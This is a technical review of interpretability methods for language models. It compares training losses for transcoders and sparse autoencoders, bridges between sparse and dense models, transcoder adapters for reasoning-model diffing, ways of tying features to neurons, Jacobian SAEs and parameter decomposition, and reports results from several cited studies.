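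Downstream reconstruction is a more demanding test for a single SAE than for a full replacement. With one SAE, the original network's layers compute everything that follows, so the later activations show how the original responds to the SAE's output. In a full replacement, other transcoders compute the later activations and can make them match by a different mechanism. For example, the CLT for the Boolean network would have no downstream error.

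The end-to-end losses made training take 2 to 3.5 times as long. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) proposes a faster method: train an SAE locally and add the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, or 0.5 to 10% of a typical run. The weight on the KL term changes with every batch so that the term stays equal in size to the reconstruction error. This method improved performance slightly more than full end-to-end training did. It might also keep the features closer to those found by local training, but better predictions are not evidence that it did. When Lindsey and colleagues finetuned transcoders on KL divergence, the predictions improved but the replacement score got slightly worse.

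### Bridges between two models

A bridging loss is computed by running part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, introduced it for a different kind of replacement, a transformer trained with most of its weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes circuits easier to read. But these transformers are new models, so their circuits don't explain an existing dense model unless the two models are linked.

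Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside bridges to a dense one. Each bridge sits before an attention or MLP sublayer and has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. Besides the ordinary language-modelling loss, they penalise translation errors in both directions. They also run hybrid models, which start in one network and switch to the other through a bridge, and penalise the KL divergence between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

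Ideally, training would cover every combination of sparse and dense layers. A four-layer model has eight sublayers, which gives 256 combinations. Only 14 of these switch between the sparse and dense models exactly once. Gao and colleagues train on these single switches and describe this as a first-order approximation to the full set.

They tested the result by steering the dense model in two Python tasks. In the first task, a channel in the sparse model represented whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark. They changed it to its single-quote value on a prompt with a double quote, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second task, they edited a channel for whether the current line should end in a colon. This also moved the prediction in the expected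 direction, but less steeply, which they describe as consistent with a partial edit.

Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. The tests show that some of the sparse model's channels correspond to directions that the dense model uses, but not that the two models compute those channels in the same way. There is also no comparison with bridges trained without the hybrid runs. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting a bridged model to a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

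### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, brought bridging losses to transcoders. They wanted to know what changes in a language model when further training turns it into a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering. Their replacement keeps the reasoning model's attention layers, puts the earlier base model's MLPs back in, and adds a transcoder beside each MLP:

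$$\hat{h}_\ell = \hat{h}'_\ell + MLP^\ell_{base}(\hat{h}'_\ell) + T^\ell(\hat{h}'_\ell),$$

where $\hat{h}'_\ell$ is the stream after attention and $\hat{h}_\ell$ is the stream after the MLP. The transcoder $T^\ell$, or adapter, only has to supply the difference between the old MLP and the new one. Each feature writes only to its own layer.

The loss combines most of the ideas above. It includes the KL divergence at the output, the error in the replacement's own stream at every layer (divided by the squared length of the original stream), and a sparsity penalty on activations weighted by decoder length. The bridging terms are

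$$L_{r\to t} = \sum_\ell KL\big(y,\; M^N \circ \dots \circ M^{\ell+1}(\hat{h}_\ell)\big),$$
$$L_{t\to r} = \sum_\ell KL\big(y,\; \hat{M}^N \circ \dots \circ \hat{M}^{\ell+1}(h_\ell)\big).$$

$M^\ell$ is a layer of the reasoning model, $\hat{M}^\ell$ is the corresponding replacement layer, and ∘ means applying one layer after another. $L_{r\to t}$ passes the replacement's activations through the rest of the reasoning model, and $L_{t\to r}$ passes the reasoning model's activations through the rest of the replacement. No encoder or decoder is needed because both models use the same residual stream.

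Hu and colleagues trained adapters for two pairs of models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B have 28 layers each, and Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B have 64 each. They trained the adapters on about 380 million tokens of reasoning text. The adapters for the 7B pair had an L0 between 0.1 and 10, while they give 20 to 200 as typical for full reconstruction.

The table shows how often each version of the smaller model disagreed with the reasoning model about the most likely next token. It also shows the share of benchmark responses that Hu and colleagues cut short because the text had become repetitive, which was 0.2% for the reasoning model.

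| Replacement | Disagreement on next token | Responses cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Base MLPs without adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Base MLPs after full finetuning | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The denser adapters come close to full finetuning, which is roughly the best result to expect from changing only the MLPs with this training text. Sparsity has a larger effect on long responses, where small errors can accumulate over thousands of tokens. The larger adapters closely matched their reasoning model's benchmark accuracy.

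The features were about as readable as neurons. A language model described each feature from example texts, and the test measured how well that description identified other texts that activate the feature. On the texts that activated them most strongly, adapter features in the smaller model scored 0.82 to 0.84 and neurons scored 0.80, where chance is 0.50. On a random sample of activating texts, adapter features scored only 0.69 to 0.73.

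In a case study, Hu and colleagues traced the reasoning model's tendency to write "Wait" to 5,600 features, about 2.5% of all features. Removing them from the adapters reduced the word's frequency from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Suppressing the same features in the real reasoning model also shortened its responses. This is good evidence that the features capture something the model uses but, as with other steering experiments, weaker evidence of how the model computes them.

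A full replacement trained with bridging losses might not have such a low L0, because here the base model's MLPs still perform most of the computation, and no feature describes that computation. Hu and colleagues found that hesitation depends largely on it, and could not tell whether it includes the model checking its answer before writing "Wait".

### Did the bridging terms help?

Hu and colleagues replaced only the early layers, only the late layers, or a single layer of the reasoning model. Each partial replacement had a lower KL divergence than the full one, which they take as a sign that each adapter layer approximates its own target and does not rely on later layers to correct its errors. The transcoders that Bushnaq and colleagues trained on KL alone behaved very differently when conditions changed.

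Part of this result follows from the training, because the bridging terms penalise errors that arise when only the early or late layers are replaced. The single-layer test is more independent of the training because it switches from the original to the replacement and back again, which the bridging terms never do.

Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter without the bridging terms. Its activation error stayed very low, but KL divergence rose in the partial replacements, most of all when only the late layers were replaced. Those layers then received the original's activations instead of the replacement's, so the rise probably means they had learned to correct for errors in the replacement's earlier layers. This suggests that bridging reduces such compensation and that activation error is a poor way to detect it.

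Hu and colleagues estimate that the full training recipe takes roughly three times as much compute as reconstruction alone, even though they choose one layer at random for the bridge at each training step. Their formulas imply about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations for the smaller pair with the output and activation terms, and 4.8 × 10¹⁹ with the bridging terms added. Training took four and a half days on two A100 GPUs.

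### Could a bridge detect a skipped step?

For a CLT, the answer depends on what the bridge passes to it. Suppose we run the first layer of the Boolean network in the original and the second in the CLT that skips a step. If the bridge passes only the residual stream, the CLT has no active features in its second layer and can't produce the correct output, so the loss is high. If the bridge also passes what the CLT's early features write directly to later layers, the output is correct and the loss is zero.

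Blocking the long-range writes would therefore expose the shortcut. Like layer-by-layer Jacobian matching, however, it would also penalise legitimate sharing and push the CLT towards a PLT. Hu and colleagues mention cross-layer features as a possible extension of their adapters, but say they are less straightforward to incorporate. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have trained a CLT with bridging losses.

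In a PLT, bridging would not expose a late "Austin" feature that reads "Dallas" instead of "Texas". The original's stream contains both, so the feature still gives the right answer when it reads that stream. The replacement's stream also contains "Texas", so the original's late layers can continue from it correctly. Bridging checks that each model can continue from the other's activations, but not which parts of those activations it uses.

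The table compares the losses on two faults in the Dallas example, assuming that the final answer is correct.

| Loss | Penalises a missing "Texas"? | Penalises "Austin" computed from "Dallas"? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reconstruction | Yes | No | Errors compound when all layers run together |
| Reconstruction on the replacement's activations | Yes | No | Layers must train together and may compensate for one another |
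| KL at the output | No | No | Training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long for one SAE; unstable features |
| KL with downstream reconstruction | Yes | No | Similar training time; about a third more active features than KL alone |
| Bridging | Yes | Only in a CLT, with long-range writes blocked | More than doubles the compute for adapters |

To constrain causes more generally, training would have to change the activations that cross the bridge. For example, it could replace "Texas" with "California" in the original's stream, run the remaining layers of both models and penalise any difference between their predictions. Each step would need one more pass through the original, because the altered stream has a new correct output. Training would also need a way to choose realistic changes, perhaps by copying part of the stream from another prompt.

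None of these studies trained transcoders this way. The closest evidence comes from Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition, which was trained with random and adversarially chosen parts of the network switched off. Its loss increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three test conditions, which they attribute partly to this varied training. The decomposition was less accurate than the best transcoders under the conditions those transcoders were trained for, but Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as an expected result of faithfulness.

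## Does tying features to the network's own neurons help?

Lange and colleagues suggest another kind of loss, which would reward features whose activations correlate with those of the original network's neurons at the same layer. It is meant to train the replacement directly to track the network's internal states. They have not tested it or written it as a formula.

Suppose the loss rewards each active feature for correlating with some neuron. In the Boolean network, the CLT that skips a step has no active features in the second layer, so this loss would not penalise the omission. A loss that required every neuron to have a correlated feature would penalise it, but training could then add a second-layer feature that tracks the neuron and has a decoder of length zero. Such a feature adds nothing to a sparsity penalty weighted by decoder length, and the early features could still write the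 answer.

A feature can also correlate with a neuron for the wrong reason, as a late "Austin" feature would if it read "Dallas" instead of "Texas". Comparing their weights is a stricter test, because the weights determine what the feature reads and writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski make this comparison and also test three ways of training features to stay close to neurons.

### Features that copy neurons

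The direction that a gated neuron $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$ responds to varies from token to token. But when $g_i$ is large, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, and the gradient depends simply on $w_i^{gate}$ and $w_i^{up}$, the weights for $g_i$ and $u_i$:

$$\nabla_x a_i \approx u_i\, w_i^{gate} + g_i\, w_i^{up}.$$

If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are similar in size, the gradient points roughly along $w_i^{up} + w_i^{gate}$ when $u_i$ is positive and $w_i^{up} - w_i^{gate}$ when $u_i$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron into two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with its own input direction. This turns the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B into 20,480 units.

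A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder closely matches a neuron's input direction and whose decoder closely matches the same neuron's output direction. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. In most of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, these features form a distinct cluster, so the category does not depend entirely on the choice of threshold.

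Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, neuron features make up only 5.9% of the dictionary's features but 57.9% of the activations. At the same depth in Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features are much less common in early layers. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so it seems to pick out part of what the neuron responds to.

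Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared transcoder features with neurons at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using only their output directions. Of 16,384 transcoder features, 3.2% matched a neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.9, while 66% had no match above 0.3. They suggest that the transcoder may have broken neurons down into simpler parts, or that it may have learned features the network does not have. Many of the unmatched features are interpretable, but this does not favour either explanation, since SAEs also find interpretable features in networks with random weights.

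### Which features come back?

One way to look for invented features is to retrain from another random seed and check which features recur. The test comes from work on SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred when they changed the random starting weights.

The table shows what Shabalin and Piotrowski found when they retrained transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

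| Transcoder | Neuron features | Recurring features | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 8,100 | 9,800 | 78% |
| TopK, 262,000 features | 14,200 | 20,400 | 62% |
| TopK, 1 million features | 11,500 | 22,000 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 13,000 | 67,000 | At most 19% |

In the TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, 89% of neuron features recurred, compared with 3% of the others. Making the dictionary four times larger added only 1,600 recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that wider transcoders are unlikely to find many more stable features, and that most of the stable ones were already present as neurons.

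The JumpReLU result is hard to reconcile with the second half of that conclusion, since at least 54,000 of its recurring features match no neuron. The sparsity method evidently affects which features recur. Paulo and Belrose had also found that TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones, even at equal sparsity.

Traces of the random starting weights probably explain part of the instability under TopK. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the encoders of non-neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, with values spread almost evenly over the whole range. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if an encoder still has a cosine of $c$ with its starting direction, its cosine with an otherwise identical feature from another seed is at most about $1 - c^2$. When $c$ is above 0.55, the feature falls below the threshold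 of 0.7 even if both runs learned exactly the same thing, which would rule out roughly two-fifths of the non-neuron features.

Features that do not recur may also describe something real in a different way each time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature recurred. The unstable features mattered little individually. Removing four of them for every stable one, to allow for how rarely they fire, still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. But as a group, they occupied much the same subspace in every run, as if each SAE had used different axes for it. The subspace is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, so it only loosely constrains what the features could be. Still, its recurrence means that "invented"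 is too strong a description of non-recurring features in general.

### Neuron features and the Jacobian

The better evidence for neuron features comes from derivatives. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the Jacobian cosine separately for neuron features and for the other features. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone score about 0.3, the same as the full transcoder, while the other features score about 0.05. The later layers of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models show the same pattern.

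The score of 0.05 counts against the non-neuron features, at least as descriptions of how the layer responds to small changes. Copies of neurons are bound to score well because the original Jacobian is a sum over neurons, but a feature that faithfully combined several neurons should score well too. Suppose ten neurons are active with a derivative of 1. Each reads an equal mix of a shared direction and its own direction, and writes an equal mix of a shared output direction and its own. A feature that reads and writes only the shared directions has an inner product of 5 with the layer's Jacobian, while a copy of one neuron has 3.25.

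A case study of addition gives less clear evidence. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons at layer 18. In one transcoder for that layer, 87 features write into the same output subspace. Of these, 63 closely match one of the neurons' output directions and 24 match less well. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 from the MLP's output reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 reduced it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them lowered accuracy much further once the other 63 were gone, so they must carry some of the signal for addition. Accuracy can stay steady until damage passes a certain point, which would explain why removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect.

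### Three ways to tie features to neurons

If neuron features are the faithful part of a transcoder, it might help to train transcoders to have more of them. The first method, neuron initialisation (NI), changes only the starting weights. Each feature's encoder starts as the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron, with a random sign and 10% random noise so that features with the same starting direction can diverge. The decoders start at zero, and training then proceeds as usual.

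With about 262,000 features and 20,480 directions, roughly 13 features start from each direction, and most stay close to it. With NI, 92% of encoders have a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% under random initialisation. For decoders, the share is 93%, compared with 12%. NI also reaches a given loss sooner and leaves fewer features permanently inactive. But the encoders' alignment is mostly left over from initialisation, so it is not evidence that the transcoder independently found the right units.

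A Neuron Feature Transcoder (NFT) builds the tie into the architecture. Each neuron and sign becomes the parent of 16 features, which gives 327,680 features in this layer. On each token, an NFT works as follows:

1. It computes the activations of the original neurons and keeps the top 64 as active parents.
2. It computes the features of those parents only, and keeps the four most active features for each parent.
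3. From these candidates it keeps the 32 most active features overall, which write to the output as in any transcoder.

Each feature's encoder also includes its parent's input direction, scaled by a learned amount. A feature can therefore never fire without its parent, and it is meant to pick out one of the things the parent responds to. Computing so few features could in theory make the encoder about 160 times faster, but memory traffic limits the actual speedup to about twofold. Tying features to parents also makes interpretation harder, because a graph of why a feature fired would also have to show why its parent was among the 64 most active neurons, which depends on all the other neurons.

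The third method adds a loss term called the Sparse Neuron Reconstruction Loss (SNRL) to a transcoder that starts from NI. It allows a feature to combine several neurons, but only a few. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the encoder and decoder of feature $j$, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ the input and output directions of neuron $i$. Each training step computes the similarities

$$s_{ji}^{enc} = \cos(e_j, p_i), \qquad s_{ji}^{dec} = \cos(d_j, q_i),$$

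and selects the set $S_j$ of four neurons with the largest $|s_{ji}^{enc}| + |s_{ji}^{dec}|$. It then rebuilds each side of the feature from those four neurons, weighted by similarity, and rewards a close match:

$$c_j^{enc} = \cos\Big(e_j, \sum_{i\in S_j} s_{ji}^{enc}\,p_i\Big), \qquad c_j^{dec} = \cos\Big(d_j, \sum_{i\in S_j} s_{ji}^{dec}\,q_i\Big),$$

$$L_{SNRL} = -\lambda \sum_j \big(c_j^{enc} + c_j^{dec}\big),$$

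with $\lambda = 0.05$. If the neurons' directions are perpendicular, each match is the square root of the sum of the four squared similarities. A copy of one neuron scores 1, and so does an equal mixture of four. An equal mixture of 20 scores $\sqrt{4/20}$, or 0.45.

Part of the motivation for allowing mixtures of neurons came from how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons at layer 22 are active during the translation, but none of them represents "red" alone. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "teddy". Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature specific to "red". They could rebuild its decoder from four neurons with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 from the best single neuron.

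### What the ties changed

The table compares transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, all with 32 active features per token.

| Training | FVU | KL divergence | Jacobian cosine | Cluster match | Match from other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.195 | 1.29 | 0.225 | 0.937 | 0.731 |
| NI | 0.209 | 1.16 | 0.238 | 0.918 | 0.629 |
| NFT | 0.221 | 1.15 | 0.230 | 0.918 | 0.598 |
| SNRL | 0.213 | 1.38 | 0.232 | 0.927 | 0.657 |

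All three interventions worsened reconstruction by 7% to 13%. NI and NFT improved KL divergence by about 10%, while SNRL worsened it. The Jacobian cosine rose by at most 0.013.

For comparison, a baseline transcoder with 64 active features has an FVU of 0.166, a KL divergence of 0.77 and a Jacobian cosine of 0.276, so doubling the number of active features raised the cosine about four times as much as NI did. If these metrics change linearly with the logarithm of the number of active features, NI improves KL and Jacobian cosine about as much as adding six active features would, and worsens reconstruction about as much as removing nine. The figures are for one layer and have no error estimates, so the ranking of the three methods by Jacobian cosine could easily change.

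The small rise in cosine is surprising, because neuron features account for nearly all of a standard transcoder's score, and NI raises the share of activations that come from features resembling neurons from 65% to 95% (at a cosine threshold of 0.5). Redundancy may be part of the reason, since several near-copies of the same neuron on one token add little beyond a single copy. The ceiling set by sparsity does not fully explain the small rise, since the MLP's own neurons get closer to that ceiling.

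The last two columns show whether features divide a neuron's activations into recognisable groups, such as uses of "red" and uses of "transparent". For each of 50 neurons, a language model saw ten examples from each of two groups and had to decide which group another example belonged to. Guessing would score 0.5. In the harder version, it saw examples that activate the four other neurons closest to each group.

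The harder version is more relevant to NFT and SNRL because it tests whether a few neurons are enough to describe a feature. The baseline scored 0.731, and all three interventions scored lower. The highest score, 0.764, came from k-means clustering of the MLP's activations, without a transcoder. Tying features to neurons therefore made the features look more like neurons but did not make neurons more useful for working out what the features mean.

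SNRL may also have undone some of the mixing it was meant to encourage. At least one of a feature's second- to fourth-closest neurons was among the 128 most active neurons on 77% of the tokens where the feature fired in the baseline, compared with 57% with SNRL. The loss scores a copy of one neuron as highly as a mixture of four, and features start training as near-copies, so it puts little pressure on them to become mixtures.

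### Would these ties prevent the known faults?

None of these experiments tested for skipped computation or datapoint features, but the toy networks suggest what to expect. In the Boolean network, the shortcut feature for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) reads $a - b + c - d$. One of the network's neurons reads $a - b$ and another reads $c - d$. The feature has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and what it writes to the first layer also has a cosine of 0.71 with each neuron's output, so it would count as a neuron feature at a threshold of 0.7. Its SNRL score would be perfect because it is an equal mixture of two neurons, and an NFT would allow it to fire because both neurons are active on that input.

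An exact tie would prevent the shortcut. If every first-layer encoder had to point along a single neuron's input direction, each feature would depend only on $a - b$ or only on $c - d$. No sum of such features can compute the answer, because making $a$ and $b$ differ would change the sum by the same amount whatever $c$ and $d$ were, while the true answer changes only if $c$ and $d$ also differ. The CLT would then need a second-layer feature. NI starts encoders in those directions but lets them move during training, and no one appears to have trained a CLT with any of these ties.

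The datapoint feature for (1, 1, 1) is also an equal mixture, this time of three neurons, so SNRL would not discourage it. SNRL might discourage datapoint features in a language model, where a memorised passage probably activates many more than four neurons.

### Using the neurons themselves

The most exact tie is to drop the transcoder and keep the neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do in their pruned replacement. If $y$ is the output of the $k$ most active neurons on a token, the replacement computes

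$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\,y + b,$$

where $W_{recon}$ is a learned matrix that starts as the identity and is no larger than the matrix of a skip connection.

Without the correction, the pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B have an FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting the average output on every token. With the correction, they beat transcoders on KL divergence but not on FVU, and the same pattern appears in the other models tested. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction was trained partly on KL divergence and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report finetuning the transcoders in the same way. The correction also changes what each neuron writes, so it may lose some of the faithfulness that comes from using the network's own weights.

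Pruning a model to a small set of its own neurons can produce a useful circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping about 200 neurons and holding every other neuron at its average activation preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. These circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Older comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they built the non-SAE circuits from the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of its neurons, which made those circuits about 100 times larger.

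In the capital-city task, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for the step from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer. A neuron circuit cannot skip a step the way a CLT can, because each neuron writes only to its own layer. However, the circuit can leave out neurons that matter on other prompts. The subject-verb test also covers only a few simple sentence patterns.

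Neurons are harder to interpret than features outside their strongest activations. In a test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, a language model that saw only the strongest-activating examples could tell neurons apart about as well as it could tell transcoder features apart. The neurons' scores fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

Single neurons also detect narrow concepts poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and chose the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the example that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the word pair in 75.6% of cases. For neurons, the figure was 0%. A classifier that used eight neurons could still detect the pairs almost perfectly, so the information was present but no single neuron was specific to it. The transcoder's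 advantage depends on how it is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6% for a standard TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one trained to work at several dictionary sizes.

In all eight models tested, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single transcoder feature on 113 broader classification tasks, which covered subjects such as sentiment and programming languages. Pruned neurons are therefore a serious alternative for late layers and broad concepts, but they are less suitable for early layers, where narrow features like word pairs matter more.

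### Are neurons the right units?

The original reason for using transcoders was superposition. In a network with superposition, features that copy neurons can match the derivatives and still be uninterpretable. Rewarding such copies during training would presuppose an answer to a question that the transcoder was supposed to resolve.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model in which the right units are known. It has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active affect the output, which forces the neurons to specialise. In automated tests, they were much easier to interpret than the neurons of an ordinary model with the same loss.

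They then trained a transcoder on one layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and the same number active, so that it could in principle copy the layer. It reconstructed the output with an error of 1%, but on average the feature closest to each neuron had a cosine of only 0.709 with that neuron's output direction, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. The best argument for something like NI is that ordinary training does not fully find the neurons even when they are the right units and a perfect copy is possible.

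Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar when they trained a new dense MLP to imitate one of the same size and architecture from Gemma 3 4B. 27% of the original neurons had no close match in the copy. It seems easy to train a copy that reproduces a layer's outputs without reproducing its neurons.

In a second experiment, which supports the opposite case, Korznikov and colleagues compressed the sparse layer into an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer had. Each original neuron was then associated mainly with about 20 of the new ones, and each new neuron with about 150 of the original ones. One new neuron combined words for body parts with expressions of time. A transcoder tied to these neurons would be faithful to the compressed layer's weights, but its features would be as mixed as the neurons. If a concept were spread equally over 20 neurons, the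 four-neuron limit in SNRL would also push training away from learning that concept.

The figure of 20 is probably too high. Eight of the original neurons are active at once, and the method attributes all the activity in the compressed layer to each of them, including activity caused by the other seven. The layer was also compressed on purpose, and real MLPs may be less mixed, especially in late layers, where ordinary transcoders repeatedly learn features that match individual neurons without being trained to do so.

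Both layers would be good tests of NI, NFT and SNRL. The ties should bring the transcoder closer to the known units in the sparse layer, but might pull it away from those units in the compressed layer. The size of that pull would show how risky it is to assume that neurons are the right units. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have run either test.

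## Can the original computation be kept and only its description made sparse?

Transcoders replace a network's layers, and most fixes for them try to make the replacement compute more like the original. Another approach keeps the original computation and trains only a description of it. A bad description cannot change what the network computes, but it can still divide the computation into parts the network does not have.

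### Two dictionaries around an unchanged MLP

In the Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues, the features of the input SAE affect those of the output SAE through the real MLP. With ordinary SAEs, many active input features each affect many active output features, so Farnik and colleagues penalize these effects.

Let $d_j$ be the direction that input feature $j$ writes, $e_i$ the direction that output feature $i$ reads, and $\hat{x}$ the first SAE's reconstruction of the MLP's input. The effect of a small change in feature $j$ on feature $i$ is then

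$$J_{ij} = e_i^\top\, J_{MLP}(\hat{x})\, d_j.$$

Each SAE keeps the $k$ most active features on a token, and training minimises

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

Unlike Jacobian matching, this involves only the original's Jacobian, and training looks for features that make most of its entries small.

The full matrix would be far too large to compute. In a model of width 1,000 with 32,000 features in each SAE, it would have about a billion entries per token. But only the $k^2$ entries that connect active features matter, which is 1,024 entries for $k = 32$. Farnik and colleagues repeat the top-$k$ selection inside the function they differentiate, so that every derivative with respect to an inactive feature is exactly zero. For an MLP without gates, three matrix multiplications then give the rest:

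$$J_{active} = (E\,W_2)\;\mathrm{diag}(\phi'(z))\;(W_1 D).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's input and output weights, $\phi'(z)$ is the slope of each neuron's nonlinearity, and $E$ and $D$ hold the directions $e_i$ and $d_j$ of the active features. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds about a tenth to the training time of a pair.

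In the language model Pythia-410m, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries, while reconstruction only slightly worsened. The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. Farnik and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights. The real model's Jacobians were sparser, and the penalty improved them more. This suggests that the sparsity partly reflects something the network learned, although it doesn't show that the individual connections are the right ones.

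A derivative describes only small changes, so a connection with a derivative of zero might still matter for larger ones. Farnik and colleagues tested this by subtracting 1 from active input features, whose median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of feature pairs, the output feature changed by about as much as the derivative predicted. However, the test changes only one feature at a time on a given token, and the derivative may differ on another token. A connection found in one prompt therefore can't be treated as a general rule, whereas a connection between two transcoder features can.

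### True derivatives, doubtful features

Keeping the original MLP avoids one fault of PLTs, in which a late "Austin" feature could read from "Dallas" instead of "Texas". With Jacobian SAEs, the MLP itself determines how "Austin" responds to each of these features, so if the MLP uses only "Texas", the derivative of "Austin" is large only with respect to "Texas".

This works only if the input SAE has separate features for "Dallas" and "Texas". If the two nearly always occur together, the SAE could combine them into one feature, which would leave room for another feature. The Jacobian penalty would also favour combining them. If the derivative is 1 for "Texas" and 0 for "Dallas", it is only 0.71 for a feature that mixes the two equally.

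The penalty can even favour datapoint features. Suppose a layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input, and the input (1, 1, 1) occurs repeatedly. With one feature per number for both the input and the output, the Jacobian has three entries of 1. With a single feature for the whole input and another for the whole output, it has one entry of 1, so the penalty is a third as large. Unlike a datapoint feature in a transcoder, this input feature doesn't make the computation wrong, because the real layer still runs. If its activation is halved, the layer receives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and returns the right answer. But the graph no longer shows that the layer handles each number independently.

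Jacobian SAEs also cover one MLP at a time, and the published method works only for MLPs without gates. Farnik and colleagues expect that extending it to gated MLPs will be fairly easy.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition describes a network by dividing its weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Its components should add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. Braun and colleagues call the first requirement "faithfulness", but it is narrower than mechanistic faithfulness because it concerns only the components' sum.

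Every APD component is as large as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by splitting each weight matrix $W^\ell$ into rank-one pieces. Piece $c$ reads along a direction $v_c$ and writes along a direction $u_c$. The faithfulness loss of this method, SPD, is

$$L_{faith} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_\ell \Big\|W^\ell - \sum_c u_c^\ell\,(v_c^\ell)^\top\Big\|_F^2,$$

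where $N$ is the number of weights in the network. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank, which allows for superposition.

A small additional network predicts how important each piece is on each input, from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importance. It also multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the original network's output. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while a piece with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from off to on without affecting the output.

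VPD, the successor to SPD, is a weight decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues trained with both adversarial and random ablations. For each matrix, VPD adds a leftover component equal to the difference between the matrix and the sum of its pieces, so the pieces and the leftover sum exactly to the original matrix. Training keeps this leftover small and always treats it as unimportant.

### What the sum guarantees

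When every component is on, a parameter decomposition is the original network, so it gives the same output on any input. No transcoder has this property. Parameter decompositions also meet Bushnaq's criterion automatically, since removing a component changes the network's weights.

But the explanation of any one input uses only a few components, and the sum alone hardly constrains those. Two rank-one components are enough to describe the earlier layer that multiplies two-dimensional vectors by five. A decomposition with one component for each of 100 evenly spaced directions could use a single component on each of those inputs. But for each component to give the right output alone, all 100 together would have to multiply vectors by 250. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that requiring the components to sum to the original weights prevents this kind of feature splitting.

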